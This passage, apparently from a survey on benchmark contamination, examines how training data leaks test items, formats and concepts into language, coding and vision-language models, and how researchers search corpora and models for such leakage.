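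Their search of the instruction data for Alpaca and Vicuna, two fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, is similarly ambiguous. Alpaca's data contained eight examples of a film-review task on which it beat LLaMA by 14.6%, and Vicuna's contained 33 examples of an inference task on which it gained 10.6%. But Alpaca's largest gain, 24.2%, was on a task for which they found no examples. Either the search missed some examples, or general practice in following instructions was enough to produce the gain.

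A comparison of two successive versions in the GPT-3 series is more persuasive. Performance rose on datasets released before 2021 and fell on later ones, whereas a general improvement in following instructions should have helped with both.

The finding that language models rarely do better than a trivial baseline on fresh material no longer describes current models. In 2026, two coding agents passed more than 60% of their attempts at newly modified programming tasks, which can't be solved by always guessing the most common label. This doesn't refute Li and Flanigan's explanation of the earlier results, since the newer agents have very likely had a great deal of practice at programming.

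### Training on the test task

By late 2023, developers were deliberately giving models such practice. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks at training time, excluding training on the test items themselves. Qwen's developers, for example, included instruction data in pretraining, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining mixtures partly by the effect on benchmark scores, which uses knowledge of the task even if no document resembles a test question.

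Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard all this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Their concern is that it distorts comparisons between models. To measure the distortion, they tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and on GSM8K. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r* + ε.

*A* is accuracy and *C* is the computing power used in pretraining. The accuracy from guessing, *r*, is 25% for questions with four options. Accuracy stays at that level until log *C* reaches the threshold *c*ₑ, then rises at rate α. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal computing power. Random error is ε.

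The newer models led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Developers may have learned to use computing power better, or the newer models may have practised more on this kind of test. To try to separate these explanations, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same practice.

1. For MMLU, they gathered about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 maths problems from two public collections.
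2. They fine-tuned all 56 models on the relevant data for three passes.
3. They tested the models again and re-estimated θ.

The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved much more than the newer ones, often rising more than ten points from chance level, as one would expect if the newer models had already had most of the benefit.

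They also reproduced the lead artificially by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task data for one pass. This put the copies 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 ahead on GSM8K. Giving both groups the full practice then reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each benchmark. The adjustment can therefore remove an advantage known to come from practice.

### Knowledge or familiarity with the format

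The best evidence on MMLU involves no extra training. Researchers can give a language model a multiple-choice question in two ways. In the first, the prompt lists lettered options and the model names a letter. In the second, known as cloze evaluation, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation. Both test the same knowledge, but only the first requires the model to handle lettered options.

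Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried both formats on MMLU and on two benchmarks that normally use the cloze format, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). The table gives the percentage-point gap between newer and older models at equal computing power. The newer models are ahead wherever the gap is large.

| Benchmark | Cloze format | Lettered options | Lettered options, after equal practice |
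|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | about 7 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models lost their lead on MMLU in the cloze format, so the lead probably came from being better at choosing between lettered options. If they had known more or had memorised the questions, they should have kept some of it. These tests also put several solved questions in the prompt, five for MMLU, so they weren't zero-shot even in the loose sense. Those five examples evidently didn't help as much as training on thousands.

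### Rankings and emergent abilities

Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 scored higher than Llama 2 at every level of computing power, and Pythia models of every size did no better than chance. Pythia's corpus is a collection of curated datasets that probably contain little practice for such tests, whereas Qwen 1.5's deliberately includes instruction data. After equal practice, the three families followed much the same curve, so Qwen's original scores were little reason to choose it as a base model for fine-tuning.

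Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also estimated how much models released since November 2023 had raised the best accuracy available at each level of pretraining compute. On both benchmarks, the adjustment cut this improvement to between a fifth and a sixth of what it had been. Newer models do have the advantage of being smaller for similar performance. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters performs about as well as Llama 2 with 70 billion, used similar pretraining compute, and takes much less computing power to run.

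The adjustment also affects claims about emergence, in which small models perform at chance and an ability appears suddenly in larger ones. Among the older models, accuracy on MMLU began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining. After these models were trained on 64,000 practice questions, it began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times less. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of pretraining operations then explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%.

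An earlier explanation attributed emergence to all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy, which give no credit for getting closer to the right answer. But the jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, which depends on the probabilities a model gives to the options. Accuracy rose more smoothly in the cloze format, so much of the apparent jump in knowledge came from models becoming able to answer with a letter.

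This interpretation is less certain for GSM8K. A model learns little of the law or medicine tested in MMLU by practising on other multiple-choice questions, but it can learn mathematics from 600,000 maths problems. A small model that starts solving GSM8K problems after such training may have gained a new ability.

### Fair comparison or equal leakage

The adjustment equalises the leakage across models but can't remove what a model learned from its corpus. By the end, every model has been trained on at least 100,000 practice examples, so none of the scores is strictly zero-shot. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the adjustment to the spread of altitude training after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban such training, and other athletes took it up.

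That is enough for some comparisons. Developers usually adapt a base model before they release it, so they need to know how well it will do after adaptation. Scores after equal practice estimate this better than the original scores do, because practice has diminishing returns. If models learn nearly everything they can from 100,000 such examples, it hardly matters that one had already seen another 50,000. The experiment with the older models suggests that this holds for MMLU and GSM8K. It would need checking for tasks on which models keep improving with more data, such as long programming jobs.

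A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers will probably retain many of them after practising on other questions. Giving every model the same practice would therefore do little to correct the scores of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which reproduced most of several test sets.

Practice on the task can also remove differences between models that matter to users. Suppose one developer's model learns to answer questions from ordinary web text, while another's needs thousands of solved examples first. The first model is better for anyone who wants to use it without fine-tuning, yet the two may score the same after practice. The original score is more useful for judging what a model can do as delivered, and the score after practice is more useful for comparing pretraining methods.

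### Small changes to familiar coding tasks

A test designer can also change the task instead of the model. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, does this with 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's designers wrote its tasks from scratch and never submitted them to the public software projects they were written for, which limits contamination. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the reference solution and tests to match.

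*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun of the comparison with two agents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 75.8% of its attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% at the modified ones, a drop of 13.3 percentage points. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's pass rate fell by 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. Qin and colleagues take these drops as a sign that the agents may be overfitted to the benchmark. They suspect "benchmaxxing", in which developers optimise for a benchmark without using the test items, perhaps by training on imitations of its tasks.

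Chance is unlikely to explain either drop. Each agent attempted every original task four times and every modified task twice. If nearly all of these attempts counted, random variation between attempts gives the difference between original and modified scores a standard error of at most about 4 points, much smaller than either drop.

The modified tasks may simply be harder. An extra requirement gives the agent another chance to make a mistake, and changed starting code may require a longer solution. In that case, even an agent that had never practised on anything like DeepSWE would lose points. The similar drops for two agents from different companies are consistent with this explanation, but also with both companies having trained on similar tasks.

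Faulty tests could have the same effect. Changing a task means rewriting its tests, and a test that is too narrow will reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and training leakage as reasons for abandoning another coding benchmark. If MaxxBench's new tests contain more mistakes than DeepSWE's, part of the drop comes from the tests rather than the agents.

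Looking at how the agents fail would help separate these explanations. If an agent ignores the lowercase rule and writes the filenames that the original task required, it is probably following a habit. If it follows the new rule but makes an unrelated mistake, the modified task may just be harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a failure of the first kind on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench. When Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker edited a task to contradict one of its hidden rules, Kimi K3.1 continued to apply the old rule. As another control, programmers who know neither version could attempt both, which would show how much harder the changes make the tasks.

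Both agents' success rates on the modified tasks were still about four-fifths of their original rates, so much of their skill carried over to the changed requirements, even if familiarity caused the entire drop. It is also unclear from the drop what the agents had practised on, since exposure to DeepSWE's own tasks, to close imitations or to many similar programming jobs could each produce it.

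## Seen images and seen concepts in vision-language models

A vision-language model's exposure to a test item can be partial. Suppose the item is a photograph of a Kentucky warbler, and the model must name the species. The pretraining corpus may contain that photograph with the caption "a visitor to our garden", which leaks the image but not the answer. It may contain the photograph with the bird's name, which leaks both. Or it may contain only other photographs of Kentucky warblers, which makes the concept familiar without leaking the test item.

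### Copies of test images in CLIP's corpus

Radford and colleagues measured after training how much CLIP's corpus overlapped with the test images of 35 datasets. Removing those images before training would have required them to know every future benchmark.

1. They ran a duplicate detector on each test image to find its closest matches in the training data.
2. They inspected the matches by hand and chose a similarity threshold for each dataset that kept false matches rare.
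3. They put test images above the threshold in an "Overlap" set and the rest in a "Clean" set.
4. They compared CLIP's accuracy on the whole dataset with its accuracy on the Clean set.

The detector found no overlap in nine datasets, most of them synthetic, specialised or newer than the corpus. The median overlap was 2.2% and the mean 3.2%. Overall accuracy shifted by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets, and only two of those shifts were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest gain was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, which had 12.1% overlap.

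The gains are small partly because the overlaps are small. If a share *s* of the test images overlaps, then

accuracy on all images − accuracy on Clean = *s* × (accuracy on Overlap − accuracy on Clean).

For Birdsnap, this means CLIP did about 0.6 / 0.121 = 5 points better on the overlapping images than on the others. Country211, where the task is to name the country a photograph was taken in, had the largest overlap (21.5%), but its gain of 0.2 points means CLIP did only about 1 point better on the overlapping images. That fits the earlier observation that the captions of these copies often don't mention the location, so CLIP often saw the image in training without the answer.

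The same formula gives an upper bound on the effect of the detected copies. With 2.2% overlap, a model that got 60% of the clean images and every overlapping image right would score only 0.9 points higher overall than on the clean images alone. The kind of copies the detector finds therefore can't explain much of CLIP's performance on a typical benchmark.

The audit is less reliable for estimating how much each copy helps, because the overlapping images may be unusual in other ways. On Kinetics-700, a video benchmark, CLIP was about 20% less accurate on the overlaps, many of which were black frames between scenes. In CIFAR-100, whose images are tiny, many supposed duplicates were different pictures of similar-looking birds or planes. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises the audit for assuming that overlapping and other test images come from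 the same distribution.

A search for duplicates can't find another photograph of the same species or another drawing in the same style. Like OpenAI's audit of GPT-3, the comparison can miss gains that spread from copied test items to clean ones.

More recent audits have the same limits. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) reports that 15 of 25,417 test images were confirmed copies and that removing them changed average retrieval scores by at most 0.02 points. Removing so few images could hardly have changed the average, however much the copies affected the model.

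### Whether leaked images are simply easier

In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) searched for copies of images across seven datasets. One was LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web, which researchers used to train OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Ramos and colleagues turned each image into a vector and called two images identical if their vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, and near-identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98.

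They found copies of 1.8% of the images in Flickr30k, a captioning benchmark, and 10.7% of the test images in OpenImages, a collection of labelled photographs. These figures are probably underestimates, because in a trial with images that had been cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered, matching at the lower threshold detected only 16% of them.

OpenCLIP did much better on ImageNet validation images that had copies in its training data.

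| ImageNet validation images | Number | OpenCLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 54.2% |
| Identical copy in LAION-400M | 271 | 60.2% |
| Near-identical copy | 2,281 | 67.7% |
| No near-identical copy found | the rest | 53.5% |

The 14-point gap between the last two rows is far too large to be chance. Ramos and colleagues take it as strong evidence that OpenCLIP benefited from seeing the leaked images. As a control, they tested random samples of the same size, and OpenCLIP scored about the same on these as on the whole benchmark. But a random sample has average difficulty, so this control can't rule out that the leaked images are easier than average.

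There is some reason to think that images with near-identical copies in the pretraining data are easier to begin with. If exposure caused the gain in accuracy, identical copies should help at least as much as near-identical ones, but accuracy was 7.5 points lower on images with identical copies. The standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Photographs that exist online in many slightly different versions may tend to be clear pictures of familiar things, which any model would find easy.

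A better test is to remove the copies and train again. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, did this with a smaller version of LAION. For each ImageNet validation image, they removed the LAION images that were more similar to it than its closest match in the ImageNet training set, 377,340 images in total. Retraining on the remaining images lowered accuracy on the validation set from 68.66% to 68.62%.

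If exposure explained the whole 14-point gap, removing the copies should have lowered accuracy by roughly 4.6% × 14 = 0.6 points, but the measured drop was 0.04. Models retrained after removing images similar to other test sets mostly differed from the original by 0.2 points or less, so random variation between training runs could hide a small effect but probably not one of 0.6 points. This suggests that the gap exists mostly because the leaked ImageNet images are easier to classify.

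The comparison is inexact because the two studies defined similarity differently. The retraining corpus also included ImageNet's own training set, which contains near duplicates of 2.7% of the validation images, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw similar trends when they left the training set out.

Exposure to the answer seems to matter more. Ramos and colleagues also tested ResNet-50, which learns from ImageNet's labelled training images. They found 1,680 validation images with near-identical copies in the training set. ResNet-50 got 96% of these right when both copies had the same label and 31% when the labels differed, compared with 81% for images without copies. It had apparently learned the training labels, even where they differed from the validation labels. Some of the gap may come from ambiguity, though, since an image that people have labelled in two ways is probably hard to classify.

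For OpenCLIP, captions play the role of labels. Ramos and colleagues measured only image overlap, so their 14-point figure includes copies whether or not their captions name the object.

### Removing similar drawings, then all drawings

CLIP's reputation for generalising rests partly on benchmarks that show ImageNet's classes in other styles. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ImageNet-R contains styles such as paintings and cartoons. Models trained on ImageNet's photographs do poorly on both, and CLIP does much better. But CLIP's training data came from the web, which contains many drawings.

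Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. OpenCLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches with no similar counterpart in LAION-400M and up to 69% of those with duplicates. To test whether similarity caused this difference, they made LAION as dissimilar to the test sets as ImageNet is.

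1. They started with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M with most of its repeated images removed, and added ImageNet's training set.
2. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that.
4. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the remainder.

| Images removed from the corpus | Number removed | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
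|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing the similar images lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points. A model trained only on ImageNet with the same validation accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, 36 points below CLIP. The similar images therefore account for only about 5 points of CLIP's advantage, and something else about the corpus must explain the rest.

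One possible explanation was the drawings that remained in the pretraining data. The procedure would delete a sketch of a dog that closely resembled a test sketch, but could leave sketches of cats, cars and many other dogs. A model that has seen sketches of cats and photographs of dogs may be able to combine what it learned from each to recognize a sketch of a dog.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this by removing a whole style from the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to whether the image preserved fine texture. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest of LAION-200M, and set them so that 98% of the images they classified as natural or rendition were classified correctly.

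According to the classifiers, at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, about 16 million images, were renditions. Renditions also made up at least 6.4% of the corpus from the 2023 experiment, even after everything similar to the six test sets had been removed from it. The model that scored 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch had therefore trained on about 12 million drawings, paintings and similar images.

When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, it did noticeably worse on renditions. They conclude that training examples in the same style explain a significant part of CLIP's performance on renditions. The natural corpus was much smaller than LAION-200M, and its size alone could lower accuracy, so they also trained models on controlled mixtures of natural images and renditions. At 98% precision, the natural corpus could still contain around a million images of other kinds.

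The two experiments are compatible because they removed different kinds of training images. The first showed that CLIP can recognise a sketch without having trained on near copies or the most similar images. The second removed images in the same style, and showed that CLIP needs a good deal of training on that style. A high score on ImageNet-Sketch is therefore evidence that CLIP can recognise new drawings, but weak evidence that it can handle a style absent from its training data.

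### Counting how often a concept appears

Training data can also make a model familiar with what a picture shows, whatever its style. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) compared models' accuracy on 4,029 concepts with how often those concepts appeared in training. The concepts came from 27 test datasets (17 for classification, two for matching images with captions and eight for generating images). They included class names such as "goldfish", actions such as "brushing teeth", and nouns from captions and prompts. The 34 models were ten versions of CLIP and 24 image generators, trained on five datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs.

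To count a concept, Udandarao and colleagues searched the text and the images separately.

1. They reduced the words of each caption to their dictionary forms and indexed them. A concept of several words matched if the caption contained all of them.
2. They ran RAM++, a model that tags the contents of images, using a description of each concept written by GPT-4.
3. They counted the image-text pairs in which both searches found the concept.

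The second search is necessary because captions often don't describe their pictures. The caption and image shared no detected concept in 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of those in YFCC-15M, a dataset of Flickr photographs.

Across models and tasks, performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count. For classification, this means

*A*(*f*) = *a* · log₁₀ *f* + *b*,

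where *A* is accuracy on a concept, *f* is the number of matching pairs, and *a* and *b* are constants for a given model. Multiplying *f* by ten adds *a* points, because log₁₀(10*f*) = log₁₀ *f* + 1.

Suppose *a* is 6 and a model recognises a bird 60% of the time after 1,000 pictures. It needs 10,000 pictures to reach 66% and 100,000 to reach 72%. Each further 6 points requires ten times as many pictures, which is what "exponential data" means in the paper's title. This is a serious limitation for rare concepts, and over two thirds of the concepts in these datasets are very rare relative to the dataset's size.

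The published averages for one architecture, ViT-B-16, give an idea of the real slopes. The columns are pretraining datasets.

| Matching pairs for the concept | CC-3M | CC-12M | YFCC-15M | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 16.5% | 20.8% | 51.8% |
| 1–10 | 12.0% | 25.6% | 25.1% | 52.1% |
| 10–100 | 17.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 57.1% |
| 100–1,000 | 27.5% | 45.7% | 38.7% | 61.3% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 39.2% | 57.1% | 46.0% | 70.7% |

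From the second row to the last, accuracy rises by about 9 points per tenfold increase for CC-3M and 6 for LAION-400M.

In the row for concepts with 10 to 100 matching pairs, the model trained on CC-3M gets 17% right and the one trained on LAION-400M gets 57%. The concepts in that row differ between datasets, but those that appear so rarely among 400 million pairs should if anything be more obscure. Training on other concepts must therefore help a great deal, and accuracy on a concept depends on much more than the number of examples of it.

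The model trained on LAION-400M also gets 52% right on concepts with no matching pairs. This could be genuine zero-shot recognition, but the search for pairs is too unreliable to establish that. Udandarao and colleagues set the image tagger to avoid false matches, which makes it miss real ones, and a caption may use a different name for the same concept. They therefore left these concepts out of their main analysis.

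### Controls and a test of rare concepts

The corpus is also more likely to contain near copies of test images for common concepts, which could produce the trend by itself. Udandarao and colleagues therefore used the method from the 2023 retraining experiments to remove the 50 million images in LAION-200M most similar to ImageNet's validation set. The removal lowered accuracy substantially, but accuracy still increased with the logarithm of a concept's count. The trend also held for a model trained on 30 million synthetic image-text pairs, which were deliberately given a different mix of concepts from the web's.

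For image generators, the main measure was an automatic score of how attractive the pictures were, which is only loosely related to depicting a concept accurately. Existing human ratings showed inconsistent trends. Udandarao and colleagues then had six people judge whether Stable Diffusion's portraits of 360 public figures looked like them, and these ratings rose with how often each figure's name appeared in the captions.

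They also built Let It Wag!, a test with 130,000 images of 290 rare concepts, such as the wormsnake, the tropical kingbird and eggnog. The name refers to the long tail of the frequency distribution. Half of the concepts had fewer than 100 matching pairs in LAION-400M. The images date from after January 2023, so the models are less likely to have trained on copies of them.

All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet. The paper's main text reports a gap of up to 20 points, but its full results include larger gaps. OpenAI's ViT-L-14 model, for example, scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on the rare concepts in Let It Wag! The gap was smaller for the best models, and one trained on carefully filtered data scored 83.4% and 71.9%.

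### Whether frequency stands in for something else

Rare concepts may be harder for reasons unrelated to training. Many in Let It Wag! are bird species or aircraft models that closely resemble related ones, so a vision-language model trained equally on every concept would probably still score lower on them than on ImageNet. The main trend has a similar problem because it averages over 17 classification datasets. Common concepts often come from datasets such as CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes, and rare ones from datasets with a hundred or more similar classes.

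Frequency may also be a proxy for caption quality, because an image-caption pair is counted only if the caption names what the image shows. If people usually name a thing when they post a picture of it, the thing gets a higher count and the model learns more from each picture of it.

Later studies have found the same pattern, but they don't resolve this. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) extends it to groups of attributes such as colours, textures and camera angles, and finds that OpenCLIP generally does better on groups that LAION-400M's captions mention more often. In *GuessBench* (2025), GPT-4o guessed what scenes built in Minecraft represented. Its accuracy correlated strongly with how often the answer appeared in Dolma, a public text corpus (0.85 and 0.77, depending on how the answers were grouped).

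The correlation was high even though Dolma is only a stand-in for GPT-4o's undisclosed training data. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept counts in different image datasets correlate at between 0.63 and 0.97. A count from almost any large sample of the web will therefore predict a model's accuracy, whether the cause is the model's own training data or something that makes a concept both popular and easy. The correlations between counts and accuracy also use averages over groups of concepts, which hides how much individual concepts vary.

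To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different numbers of pictures of the same concept. The experiments with renditions did something like this for a style, and exposure mattered. It probably matters for concepts too, but the slope of 6 or 9 points may overstate the effect of frequency alone.

### New combinations of familiar objects

A picture can combine familiar objects in an unfamiliar way. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) selected test images and captions whose objects each appeared in a model's pretraining data but never all in the same training pair. They counted objects the same way Udandarao and colleagues did.

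CLIP did about as well on new combinations of objects as on known ones when it had to find the picture for a caption, and slightly worse on new ones when it had to find the caption for a picture. The geometric mean of the separate objects' frequencies predicted its success. For an object with 100 matching pairs and another with 10,000, this is √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000. A rare object therefore lowers the predicted success even when the other object is common, as one would expect if the model has to recognise both.

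This is evidence that CLIP can combine component skills, so even if it has seen every object in a picture, recognising the whole picture isn't necessarily recall. But many of the combinations may not have been new. An image-caption pair counted as containing two objects only if the caption named both, so a photograph of a dog with a frisbee, captioned "our dog at the beach", would not have counted. When a picture had three or more objects, the model may also have seen some of them together in training.

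### Questions that don't need the picture

Chat models that accept images add another source of leakage. They are usually built on a language model, so they may be able to answer a question from its text alone. In tests for MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark from 2024, models answered many questions from popular visual benchmarks without the image, so MMStar's questions were selected because they seemed to require it.

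They also proposed two measures, based on a model's score with images (*S*ᵥ), its score without them (*S*₀) and the score of the language model underneath it (*S*ₜ):

multimodal gain = *S*ᵥ − *S*₀

multimodal leakage = max(0, *S*₀ − *S*ₜ).

If a model scores 60% with images and 45% without them, and its underlying language model scores 35%, then the gain is 15 points (60 − 45) and the leakage is 10 points (45 − 35). This measure assumes that training on images shouldn't make a model better at answering questions about images it isn't given, unless the training data included those questions.

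The leakage measure can be too high or too low. Training on images also teaches facts and gives a model practice with multiple-choice questions, which could raise *S*₀ without any leakage. If the language model had already seen the questions as text, *S*ₜ would also be high, and the measure would miss the leak.

A question that requires its image can still leak once people post the image, question and answer together. By 2025, Song and colleagues had used a method called MM-Detect to audit five benchmarks, including MMStar, and had found signs of contamination across twelve models.

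### Medical images with shared sources

In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) looked for both leaked images and leaked questions. They compared the images in three medical benchmarks with 1.85 million figures from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers that is a common source of training data. They flagged a test image if it was closer to its nearest match in the archive than 99% of the archive's figures are to their own nearest matches there.

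One image encoder flagged 19.8% of the images in SLAKE, a benchmark of questions about scans and X-rays, and a stricter encoder flagged 4.2%. The rates for VQA-RAD, another radiology benchmark, were 4.9% and 0.9%. Neither encoder flagged any of 2,000 paintings.

Xu and colleagues then inspected all 20 SLAKE images that either encoder had flagged. Nineteen matched a picture of a different patient taken from the same view, such as a chest X-ray from the front, and one might have been a true copy. They conclude that SLAKE and the archive draw on similar sources, not that the archive contains SLAKE's images. An automatic search alone would have suggested that a fifth of the benchmark had leaked. (The check has limits of its own. Xu and colleagues note that confirming a true copy would take a radiologist or a record of where the image came from, and the models may have trained on images from elsewhere.)

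The overlap gave the models no consistent advantage. Xu and colleagues compared the probability each model assigned to the correct answers for flagged and unflagged images. Two of the four models did slightly better on the flagged images, and two did slightly worse. The largest advantage, for Qwen2.5-VL, was 0.27 in log probability per token, which makes each token about 30% more probable. That isn't negligible, but flagged and unflagged questions may also differ in difficulty.

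The text showed stronger signs of exposure. On OmniMedVQA, a larger collection of medical questions, all five medical and general models tested gave the questions a higher probability in their published order than in random orders. BLIP-2, an older model with no known training on medical questions, did not. A model is unlikely to favour the published order unless it trained on the file or that order makes the questions easier to predict, and BLIP-2's result makes the second explanation less likely. But the public copy of OmniMedVQA labels all its questions as training data, so developers who trained on them may have been following the label.

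## Checking the corpus or the model for traces of a task

Researchers can search a public training corpus for a task. If the corpus isn't public, they can only test the trained model for signs that the task was in its training data. Both methods can produce strong evidence that the data included a task, but they are much worse at showing that it didn't, which is what a strict zero-shot claim requires.

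### Matching strings of text

The simplest search cuts a test question into overlapping strings and looks up each one in the corpus. The strings have to be fairly long. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) took documents held out from the Pile, a public corpus of about 380 billion tokens, and removed overlapping documents from the training set. At a typical point in the held-out text, the preceding six tokens still appeared together somewhere in the training set. A shared run of five or six tokens is therefore normal for text that isn't in the corpus, which is why the usual rules require a match of 13 words or 50 characters.

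*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied a 50-character rule to 24 benchmarks and four corpora totaling about 35 terabytes of text.

1. They took 50-character strings from each question, starting a new one at every word. (For reading tests, they used the passage instead.)
2. They looked up every string in the corpus.
3. They calculated the share of strings that appeared at least once.
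4. They called a question "dirty" if the share was at least 80%, "suspicious" if it was between 20% and 80%, and "clean" if it was lower.

If 34 of a question's 40 strings are in the corpus, its share is 85% and it counts as dirty. The table gives the percentage of dirty questions for the Pile, for DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus, and for one month of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which developers select much of their data.

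| Benchmark | Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 0 | 0 | 10.0 (3 of 30) |
| MBPP | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| HumanEval | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A dirty question may appear in the corpus without its answer, so a match doesn't always expose the whole item. According to a language model that classified the matches, the question appeared with its correct answer, in the benchmark's own format, in 82.6% of the dirty cases in DCLM-baseline but only 58% of those in the 2025 crawl. A few matches were accidental. For example, the benchmark question "Where do you buy vegetables?" also occurs in an unrelated dialogue. A match in Common Crawl shows only that developers could have collected the question, because no one trains on the whole archive.

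String matching can find exact items and lightly edited copies. It found almost none of MBPP, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues found near copies of every MBPP exercise in Olmo 3's corpus. The corpora differ, but the gap is probably mostly due to what each search can detect. The 50-character search is even case-sensitive.

### Finding a phrase among trillions of words

Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so search tools such as infini-gram sort the corpus in advance. They use a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, arranged alphabetically by the words that follow. For "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted list is:

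| Position | Text from that position on |
|---|---|
| 2 | cat sat on the mat |
| 6 | mat |
| 4 | on the mat |
| 3 | sat on the mat |
| 1 | the cat sat on the mat |
| 5 | the mat |

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list. To count "the", the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it, which gives a count of two. It finds each end of the block by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for 1.4 trillion tokens. Infini-gram needed about two days on one machine to sort a corpus of that size, and then counted phrases of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average. Its index is 3.5 times the size of the tokenised corpus. Infini-gram mini uses a compressed index less than half the size of the original text, but it retrieves documents more slowly.

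*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches in the opposite direction, starting from a model's answer and looking for its sources in the model's 4.6 trillion training tokens.

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps those made of the rarest words, about one stretch per 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
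4. It merges overlapping stretches and ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the whole conversation.

This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length. In one example, the model solved a problem from AIME 2024, and the tool found one line of its calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, in the post-training data. The match shows that the model was exposed to a skill the problem requires, but it doesn't suggest that the model had seen the problem. The tool's developers also warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer, since the model might have written the same line without that document.

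Small edits can make the source of generated code harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on programs whose variables had been renamed. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, but beyond 15 tokens it fell 30 to 45 points behind a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each renamed variable breaks a long match into short pieces that many other programs share.

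### Searching by meaning

An embedding search like that of Spiesberger and colleagues can find near copies that share few words with the test item. A language model must then judge the candidates, because texts with similar vectors often share only a topic. In their sample, almost none of the least similar candidates were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of those with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

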